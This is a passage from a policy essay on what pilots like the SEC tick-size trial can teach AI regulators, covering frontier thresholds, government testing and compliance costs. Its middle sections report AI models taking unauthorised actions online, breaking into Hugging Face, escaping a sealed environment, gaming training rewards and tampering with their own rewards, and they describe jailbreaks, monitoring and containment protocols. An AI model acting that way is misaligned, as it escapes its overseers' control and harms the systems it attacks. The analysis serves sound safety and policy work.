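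As the SEC's *Joint Industry Plans Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) records, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator drew up the plan because the SEC had ordered them to. The pilot began in October 2016 and covered companies worth less than $3 billion, according to Law360's *SEC Greenlights Tick-Size Pilot For Small Stocks*. The SEC had extended it from one year to two. The plan assigned shares at random to four groups:

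| Group | Approximate size | Rule during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,400 | One-cent tick, as before |
| Test group 1 | 400 | Five-cent tick for quotes |
| Test group 2 | 400 | Five-cent tick for quotes and most trades |
| Test group 3 | 400 | As in group 2, plus a limit on matching the best public price without displaying a quote at that price |

Rindi and Werner (2019) found that the larger tick raised the cost of small orders, the size ordinary investors place, by almost 50% and market makers' profits by 40%. Pachare and Rainer (2018), in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?*, found that share prices did not react significantly when the exchanges announced which companies were in which group, so investors don't seem to have expected the companies to benefit.

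The control group was not a perfect comparison. An earlier draft of Rindi and Werner's paper, *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* (2018), presents evidence suggesting that some market makers moved from shares with a one-cent tick to the more profitable pilot shares, and that the reduced competition widened spreads on the shares they left. If spreads rose in the control group too, a simple comparison with it understates the harm from the larger tick.

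### The same tick, opposite effects

The rise of almost 50% in trading costs is an average. Rindi and Werner found that costs more than doubled for shares whose spreads the new tick size kept artificially wide, and fell by more than 10% for the others.

The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2024), its final rule on ticks, illustrates the first effect with an example. Suppose that with a half-cent tick, competition would lead to a buying price of $10.005 and a selling price of $10.015, a spread of one cent. If the tick is a whole cent, nobody can quote those prices, so the market settles at $10.00 and $10.02. The spread has doubled to two cents, although nothing about the company has changed.

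A small tick can also do harm. If a share has a spread of one dollar and a tick of one cent, a trader can jump ahead of everyone else in the queue by offering one cent more. This is called pennying, and it discourages others from posting good prices. A small tick also scatters orders over many prices, which makes large trades more complicated.

Which effect is stronger depends on how many ticks fit into the spread:

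$$\text{ticks in the spread} = \frac{\text{bid-ask spread}}{\text{tick}}$$

When only one or two fit, a smaller tick should reduce costs. When a great many fit, it should raise them.

The SEC checked this with data from the end of the pilot in October 2018, when the tick went back from five cents to one. It sorted shares by their average spread a few months earlier, in May and June. For each set of shares, it then subtracted the change in the control group from the change in the test groups:

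$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{test}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a volatile week on the markets. The table gives the SEC's estimates for the median. The last column uses the prices at which people traded, which are often better than the quoted prices.

| Spread before the tick fell | Five-cent ticks in the spread | Change in quoted spread | Change in actual trading cost |
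|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cents | About 1 | −3.4 cents | −2.6 cents |
| 6 to 9 cents | 1 to 2 | −3.1 cents | −2.1 cents |
| 9 to 15 cents | 2 to 3 | +1.2 cents | No clear change |
| Over 15 cents | More than 3 | +12 cents | +5.1 cents |

The smaller tick helped shares with narrow spreads and harmed those with wide ones, as the theory predicts. Studies of the start of the pilot support the finding for narrow spreads. The SEC's 2022 proposal for *Regulation NMS* reports that, among shares whose spreads had been close to five cents, spreads widened when the larger tick took effect. Earlier studies had conflicting results for shares with wider spreads, possibly because most of them grouped all such shares together.

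Even among shares with narrow spreads, very large orders could become more expensive after the tick fell, because fewer shares were on offer at the best price. The SEC cites research that puts the threshold at around 5,000 shares per order.

### From small companies to every company

In 2022 the SEC used these results to propose smaller ticks for shares in general. The proposal had four ticks, from a tenth of a cent to one cent, and assigned one to each share based on its average spread. The SEC acknowledged that the pilot had covered only a subset of small companies and no exchange-traded products, such as index funds that trade like shares.

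It was also fairly open about the limits of the evidence. For stocks with spreads below 1.6 cents, it thought it "reasonable to extrapolate" from the pilot and expected trading to improve. These were only 14% of stocks but 64% of the shares traded. For another 22% of stocks, with spreads between 1.6 and 4 cents, it said the evidence gave no clear prediction.

The final rule of 2024 was much more modest, adding one new tick of half a cent for shares with an average spread of 1.5 cents or less. The SEC simplified the rule partly because commenters said four ticks would be too complicated, but the change also removed the group of shares for which the pilot's results were unclear.

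Several trading firms and other commenters objected that a pilot with small companies and a five-cent tick couldn't justify a half-cent tick for everyone. The SEC replied that a large tick does harm by leaving too few ticks in the spread, and that this does "not depend on market capitalization", the total value of a company's shares. A small company's share with a 7.5-cent spread and a five-cent tick has 1.5 ticks in its spread, the same as a giant company's share with a 1.5-cent spread and a one-cent tick.

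This is a good argument, and it shows why the choice of trait matters. Many of the pilot shares resemble those of large companies in the number of ticks in their spread. If the SEC had sorted shares by company size instead, the pilot would have had no overlap with large companies, and reweighting the results would have been useless.

The market maker Citadel Securities made a cleverer objection, described in the SEC's final rule, that the pilot provided no evidence about tick sizes nobody has tried. If the pilot had raised the tick from one cent to fifteen, trading would have suffered and then recovered once the tick returned to one cent. It clearly wouldn't follow that regulators should divide the tick by fifteen again.

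The SEC could answer the objection by pointing to differences between shares, which allowed it to predict where a smaller tick would help and where it would do harm. The average recovery at the end of the pilot would not have been enough on its own. The SEC conceded that the size of the benefit might differ, since the new rule halves the tick while the end of the pilot cut it by four fifths. But it argued that the direction of the effect would probably be the same, because the smaller cut carries less risk of creating too many ticks.

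One study looked only at the most heavily traded pilot shares, which are probably the most like those of large companies, and found the same patterns, often stronger. The SEC also had some evidence from outside the pilot. When General Electric merged every eight of its shares into one, the share price rose, so the one-cent tick became smaller relative to the price, and trading costs fell by 75% as a proportion of the price. In Paris, a 2018 reform raised the tick for 339 shares and lowered it for 82, and spreads moved in the expected direction for both groups.

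None of these extra cases was a randomised trial, and General Electric is a single company. But the cases include the kind of large company that the pilot left out, and their results are consistent with the pilot's.

The argument justifies one part of the final rule but gives little support for the rest. The SEC also lowered the maximum fee that exchanges may charge investors who trade at a quoted price, which the pilot had not changed. The SEC acknowledged that lowering this fee might widen some quoted spreads.

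Some commenters wanted the SEC to try the smaller tick on a sample of shares first. The SEC refused, saying it already had enough data, and promised a staff review by May 2029. Citadel Securities' *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) again asks for a pilot. The firm has money at stake, but the request is reasonable, because the SEC could have picked large companies' shares at random and measured the effect directly. That would have been better than even a very good extrapolation.

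### Randomising a handful of developers

The SEC could extend its results because it had both random assignment and a tested explanation of why the tick matters. With random assignment alone, the SEC would have learned only that a five-cent tick was bad for small companies' shares on average, and with only an explanation it would have had to guess how many ticks are too many. The FDA had no comparison group and did not test its premise that good processes lead to safe software, and including Apple in the pilot could not make up for that.

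AI regulators can copy part of the SEC's method by recording the trait through which they think a rule works, such as whether a company can retrain its model, and reporting the results by that trait instead of by headcount. The rest of the method is much harder to copy.

The most obvious obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. The SEC had about 1,200 shares in its test groups. Suppose a regulator applied a new rule to three of six frontier developers, chosen at random. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if the rule did nothing, they would turn out to be the three safest one time in 20. The most favourable result would therefore only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and any weaker result would fall short.

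The share-price pilot also had an outcome that regulators could measure continuously during trading. A few months of trading are enough to see whether spreads have narrowed, but nobody can measure the prevention of rare disasters that way.

The companies in the SEC's pilot did not volunteer, and they had little influence over the result. A frontier developer that joined a trial would know that its conduct might determine the final rule, and could take more care than usual until the trial ended.

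Developers also compete closely. If three had to delay their models for extra tests, customers might switch to the other three, which might then rush their releases to keep up with demand. The comparison group would no longer show what happens without the rule. Market makers caused a milder version of this problem when they moved to the pilot shares, in a market with thousands of shares.

Finally, nobody has a formula for AI safety as simple as counting the ticks in a spread. Even if outside tests work because they catch faults that insiders miss, a regulator would still need to know how often they do so at start-ups and at frontier developers, and how that rate changes as models become more capable.

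Randomisation is more practical inside a single developer. The company could switch on a new safeguard for a random half of its users and compare how often people in each half obtain prohibited information. With millions of users, it could measure even a small difference within days. That would be good evidence about the safeguard, but not about whether a rule would make the company keep it once it started to cost money.

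## How rules have been tried on frontier developers themselves

Governments have tested frontier developers' models, and a few laws now apply specifically to these companies, but nobody has run a randomised trial of a safety rule across them. In 2026 the companies also paused training, shelved a release and rewrote their procedures, mostly after something had gone wrong. Regulators can use this evidence without extrapolating from start-ups, but much of it comes from a few companies describing their own conduct.

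### The harms frontier rules target

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model might give expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The EU's code for general-purpose models lists similar risks.

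Developers can measure how much a model helps people with weapons by comparing success rates with and without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a test of this kind in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. Some developers decide in advance which model abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon.

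A firm that sells one application rarely presents these risks. A start-up with a scheduling app on a rented model doesn't hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so nobody can steal them from it. A customer might ask the app about pathogens, but the same person could ask the developer's own chatbot, so the app adds little danger unless it weakens the developer's safeguards. Exceptions include small companies that sell software for designing genetic sequences or breaking into networks.

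Some of the risk also arises before release, when a developer's staff use a new model to write code and run experiments. A model that evaded monitoring then could tamper with the company's research or computers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. Start-ups usually get access to a model only after this period, so we can learn almost nothing about this period from a pilot with start-ups.

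### Where the laws draw the line

Lawmakers can't test every model for dangerous abilities before deciding whom to regulate, so they use the amount of computation in training as a first filter. The two American laws also consider a developer's revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
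| Yearly revenue | No test | Above $500 million for the fullest duties | Above $500 million for the main duties |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Start date of 1 January 2027 |

Crossing the EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do.

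Under California's SB 53, any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments on internal use. New York's legislature originally set the second test in its RAISE Act at $100 million of spending on computing instead of using revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

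These laws provide evidence that a sandbox can't, because companies have to comply whether or not they want to. OpenAI (2026) published its framework in May to explain how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code. The framework uses the term "systemic risk" for the serious risks covered by both, which suggests that a large developer can meet the two sets of duties with one process, though this relies on the company's own description of that process.

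California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year from 2027. These summaries could become one of the better public sources on frontier developers, but there are so few companies that the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

### Strong models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on California's threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses which measures developers could use to decide when to slow down. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A discussion thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,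 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include the later stages of training.

A commenter in that thread points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case SB 53 covers the company. Even then, the law's duties for each frontier model would not apply to many of the models Anthropic's customers use. A rival that trained only models below that threshold would not be covered at all.

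*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models. He said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10²⁶ threshold, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently. A company that asks for a rule likely to burden it more than its competitors is fairly credible, though this argument also promotes Anthropic's engineering.

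A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. After *n* years, the computation needed for an equally capable model is:

$$C_n = \frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{3^n}$$

After one year the model needs 10²⁶ operations and no longer exceeds California's threshold. After four years it needs about 3.7 × 10²⁴ and falls below the EU's threshold too. The threefold saving is an assumption, but a commenter in the same thread guesses that new methods in 2026 produced a gain of about that size.

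Other single measures have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because their later training differed. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more of that later training, which might make models less safe. A pilot with companies that don't train models could not have revealed this side effect.

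Anthropic would rather combine tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI than count the operations used in training. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. This approach would track danger better, but somebody has to carry out the tests. Counting operations lets a regulator set aside thousands of ordinary software firms without examining them, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. It therefore makes sense to keep the count as a first filter, set the threshold low, and use tests of ability to decide which of the remaining models need strict rules.

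### Small companies with frontier models

A low threshold will catch some small companies. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses for a given piece of text) and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data:

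$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the EU's threshold. The company had roughly 200 employees at the time, yet its model competed with leading American ones.

A well-funded start-up could afford to train even a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that training would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. Training with 10²⁶ operations would cost $140 million. These are minimum figures because they exclude failed runs, experiments and salaries.

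A revenue test treats such companies differently. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had about 20 employees and no product in early 2025, but investors valued it in the tens of billions of dollars. If such a laboratory trained a model above California's threshold, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. This makes some sense because a company without customers has no public users who could misuse its model, but thieves could still steal the weights, and the model could still do damage inside the laboratory.

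Small frontier laboratories are unusually useful to a regulator planning a pilot, because they can help show whether a rule causes trouble because of a company's size or the kind of model it builds. A small frontier laboratory has about the same compliance capacity as a start-up with a hiring tool, but a very different threat model. Its threat model is similar to that of OpenAI or Google, but its capacity is much smaller. If a rule caused trouble for the small laboratory and the start-up but not for OpenAI, the likely reason would be a shortage of staff or money. If it caused trouble for the small laboratory and OpenAI but not for the start-up, the likely reason would be the kind of model. The medical and AI Act trials in the UK, Spain and Germany included no small frontier laboratory, so neither comparison was possible.

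### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the two bodies, then under different names, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. This test concerned dangerous requests and a model then at the frontier, unlike NIST's test with television spoilers.

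More recent tests have found models acting beyond their instructions. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attempted 19 attacks in the institute's tests. A regulator also needs the number of runs to turn that count into a rate. Nineteen attempts in 100 runs would be alarming, while 19 in 10,000 would be rare but could still do serious harm given how widely people use these models.

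A test without safeguards is also weak evidence of how often the released product would do the same. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions. The company's reassurance is plausible for ordinary customers but much weaker for anyone who uses such models for security work.

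Government testers need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but anyone can download an open-weight model once it is out. The American centre could therefore test DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's help. It found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Such testing doesn't depend on developers volunteering, but it is possible only after release and only for developers that publish their weights.

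The August incident also led to new rules for the testers. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sealed environment and check it before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, tell it plainly what is off limits, and monitor it live. Some of these testers are far smaller than Anthropic, so a lesson from a frontier developer is being applied to smaller organisations. It should carry over because they run the same models.

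### Pauses, a shelved model and a useful experiment

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks in the summer of 2026 in response to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Under the new monitoring described by Fortune (2026), automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run.

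Within weeks OpenAI had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. The second pause suggests that the August measures were not enough, though the monitoring may have helped to catch the problem. Either way, regulators learn that an hour can be a long time to leave a capable model running, which a trial with a hiring tool would not have shown.

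The company has also started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. They have long been used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted. If a law required aviation-grade safety cases now, developers would probably produce documents that look like safety cases but don't show that the risk is acceptably low.

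The best sign that an internal review can change a decision is OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it, the Otago Daily Times reported in September in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The review therefore delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, and most of the pilots produced no evidence of a rule having that much effect. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. One case also doesn't show whether it would make the same choice if a competitor were about to overtake it.

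Anthropic's account of its own year is more detailed and in places unflattering. In February it discarded three days of training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Its efforts to improve security had also largely overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the incidents it reported in July took place.

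The company then ran an experiment that comes close to a controlled trial. Researchers further trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The model from before this training and several released models misbehaved less.

This is good evidence that flawed training environments can cause dangerous behaviour, and therefore that checking them is worthwhile. But a regulator can't work out from it how thorough the checks need to be, because all the environments were flawed, whereas only a small share are in a normal training run, and because Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents.

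Anthropic suspects that gaps in the checks contributed to the incidents it reported in July. After those incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, so it could have missed earlier incidents.

### Outside reviewers who can't publish what they saw

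Independent reviewers can make a developer's account more reliable if they see enough information. Anthropic (2025) tried this on itself with a pilot risk report arguing that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that later contribute to a catastrophe. The report did not cover threats in which people deliberately cause the harm, such as by getting a model's help with weapons.

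When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR notes that the report it reviewed relies substantially on evidence that is not public.

In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions mattered, which is much better than a company reporting alone. But much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and other experts can't check whether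 they would read it differently.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Using several organisations would help because their evaluators could see the same evidence and disagree about it. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, but a regulator could require every large developer to admit such evaluators.

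### The White House Accord

The US government has taken a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

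1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

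The Accord had no dates, but in early December the government's AI task force agreed deadlines with the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

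There is no sign that a pilot with small firms informed any of this. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) traces the commitments to a White House meeting with the companies' heads. Mascellino links the wording on models that access systems in unintended ways to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The layers also resemble how large listed companies control and audit their accounts, and the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC. If officials borrowed from another field, corporate auditing is a more likely source than a sandbox for start-ups.

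Practices borrowed from financial auditing are also hard to transfer, because a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting standards that the company didn't write. Under the Accord, companies set their own minimum standards, at least for now, just as developers set their own limits under NIST's framework. An auditor's approval could therefore mean much less at one company than at another.

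According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the Accord could serve as a pilot for a binding rule, and it includes the right companies. For that to work, the auditors would have to answer the same questions at all six companies and publish at least part of what they find, which nothing currently obliges them to do. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies as an alternative to regulating them.

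### Are trials with small firms still worth running?

Unlike pilots with start-ups, evidence from frontier developers comes from the kind of company in question, but it has few other statistical strengths. It covers about half a dozen companies. The developers that agree to tests, publish their mistakes and sign accords are probably more careful than those that don't, or at least more concerned about their reputation. No Chinese developer signed the Accord. A company that reports on itself may play down an incident to reassure customers, or emphasize it because a dangerous model also sounds powerful.

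Supporters of small-firm trials can fairly argue that such trials are cheaper, more open and easier to repeat than trials on frontier developers. A hospital supplier can test its software on a few hundred documents, while a frontier developer that stops a training run leaves a lot of expensive hardware idle. The MHRA published error rates for individual products, whereas METR had to withhold most of its best evidence. The MHRA also ran a second round with new companies within months, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its experiment with the 80 environments.

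Spain's trial also involved mostly obscure companies, but the government published no figures on cost or errors. Openness depends less on how well known the companies are than on whether the regulator makes publication a condition of taking part. That condition is easy to impose on a start-up that wants the publicity, but difficult to impose on a frontier developer that can refuse to join.

Evidence from small firms and evidence from frontier developers can also be gathered in sequence. Suppose a regulator wants to require sealed test environments with live monitoring. Small testing firms could first build such environments, deliberately leave flaws in them, and test whether the monitoring detects a downloadable model finding one. They could repeat this hundreds of times and publish everything. If a less capable model escapes, the design is bad and a frontier developer doesn't need to try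 it.

If the modest model stays inside the sealed environment, the regulator learns much less than if it gets out, because a stronger model might still escape. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody had known about, and a weaker model might never have found it. Someone has to test the design with the strongest models available before it becomes a rule, and only the companies that train those models can provide them before release.

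## What compliance costs small firms and frontier developers

A small firm's total cost of complying with a rule is a poor guide to a frontier developer's. This matters because officials might still hope to learn about costs from small firms, even if only frontier developers can supply the evidence on safety.

### Costs that stay the same and costs that grow

Costs that are much the same for every firm, such as reading the law, are fixed. Costs that rise with the number of products or users, or with a model's abilities, are variable. Together they make up the burden of a rule:

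$$\text{burden} = \frac{\text{fixed cost} + \text{variable cost}}{\text{revenue}}$$

Suppose that a rule's paperwork costs any company €200,000 a year. For a start-up with €2 million in revenue, that is 10%, which may be its whole profit. For a frontier developer with €20 billion in revenue it is 0.001%. Now suppose that the rule also requires tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model and monitoring of its use. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

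| Yearly cost | Start-up on a rented model | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Evaluations | €10,000 | €60 million |
| Security of the model | none | €300 million |
| Monitoring | €10,000 | €140 million |
| Total | €220,000 | €500.2 million |
| Share of revenue | 11% | 2.5% |

Assuming that the developer would pay the same total as the start-up would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than 2,000. Assuming the same share of revenue would give €2.2 billion, more than four times too high.

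The cost of evaluations and security rises with the model's capability, whatever the company's revenue. A laboratory with €50 million in revenue that trained an equally capable model would still need to spend about €360 million on them, seven times its revenue. The small firms with the most to fear from strict safety rules are therefore laboratories like this one, rather than the app makers that ACT represents.

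### One expert's estimate

The best-known figures on the cost of the AI Act come from a study that the European Commission paid for before it proposed the law, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS with two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, first priced five requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. A company not already doing any of this work would pay about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, which may help explain why the Commission's figure was only €6,000 to €7,000.

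A separate and much larger estimate covers the quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to design, test and correct its products. Setting up the system and taking a first product through assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. A company that already had such a system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 initially.

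These numbers come from two interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. Cobbaert described a hypothetical firm with 100 employees launching a single medical device. The researchers then showed the estimates to a workshop, where six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. The estimates are still a forecast by an expert at a multinational about a small firm in a heavily regulated industry.

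To estimate the cost for smaller firms, the researchers divided the bill into fixed and variable parts:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{fixed cost} + \text{variable cost} \times \frac{\text{staff}}{100}$$

They treated the yearly upkeep as entirely fixed and simply assumed that half of most other items was fixed too. For a firm with no quality management system, the formula gives these costs for one product in the first year:

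| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

About three quarters of the 50-person firm's compliance cost is fixed. The exact share depends on the assumed split between fixed and variable costs, but a ten-person firm would very likely pay far more per employee than a larger one.

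The formula should not be extended to frontier developers. It uses headcount as a stand-in for the complexity of the AI system, so it gives the same estimate, €360,000 to €570,000, for a 200-person frontier laboratory and a 200-person maker of hearing aids. It also prices staff time at €32 an hour, which is too low to hire many specialists in AI security. The study leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, as well as sales lost while a product waits for approval. The missing legal fees probably matter more for small firms, which have fewer in-house lawyers, while lost sales could easily be the larger omission for a frontier developer.

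### The €400,000 firm

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act, published headline cost estimates based on the study's figures. Mueller, who wrote the report, put the cost at €31 billion over five years for the EU economy and up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) disputes both numbers. It says the first estimate seems to apply the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. The 17% is also an upper limit, because most companies already do some of the work, such as checking that a system is accurate. The €400,000 is probably the highest set-up cost plus a year's upkeep, and only a company with no quality management system would pay all of it.

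According to Tech Monitor, the critics applied the €400,000 figure to firms with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. But the study's maximum for a 50-person firm was €319,000, and the €400,000 figure was for a firm twice that size.

The critics were right that the Commission's official figure left out the large cost of quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have these systems. Medical device makers may have them, but a new company that sells hiring software is much less likely to.

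Both disputed numbers are still being cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% and the €400,000, and a €31 billion figure appeared again in the headline of an industry article in March 2026. The same month, DIGITALEUROPE told EU lawmakers in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) that a small firm could face initial costs of €319,000 and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The €319,000 is the study's maximum for a 50-person firm, and the €150,000 is about twice the study's figure for upkeep. The statement also cites a 2025 report by the German AI Association that puts the initial cost at €600,000, including compliance staff, outside certification and managers' time. That estimate may well be closer to what a start-up would spend, but the association represents companies that would have to pay.

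The Commission's newer estimates are not much more reliable. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposed amendments to the Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. At least half of that came from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, which the Commission assumed would cost 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 each. The Commission also proposed simpler quality management for all small firms and expected about 7,000 more of them to benefit, but it did not include an amount for this in its table of savings. It admitted that it had no reliable evidence on cost for several other measures. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided.

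### Prices for frontier rules

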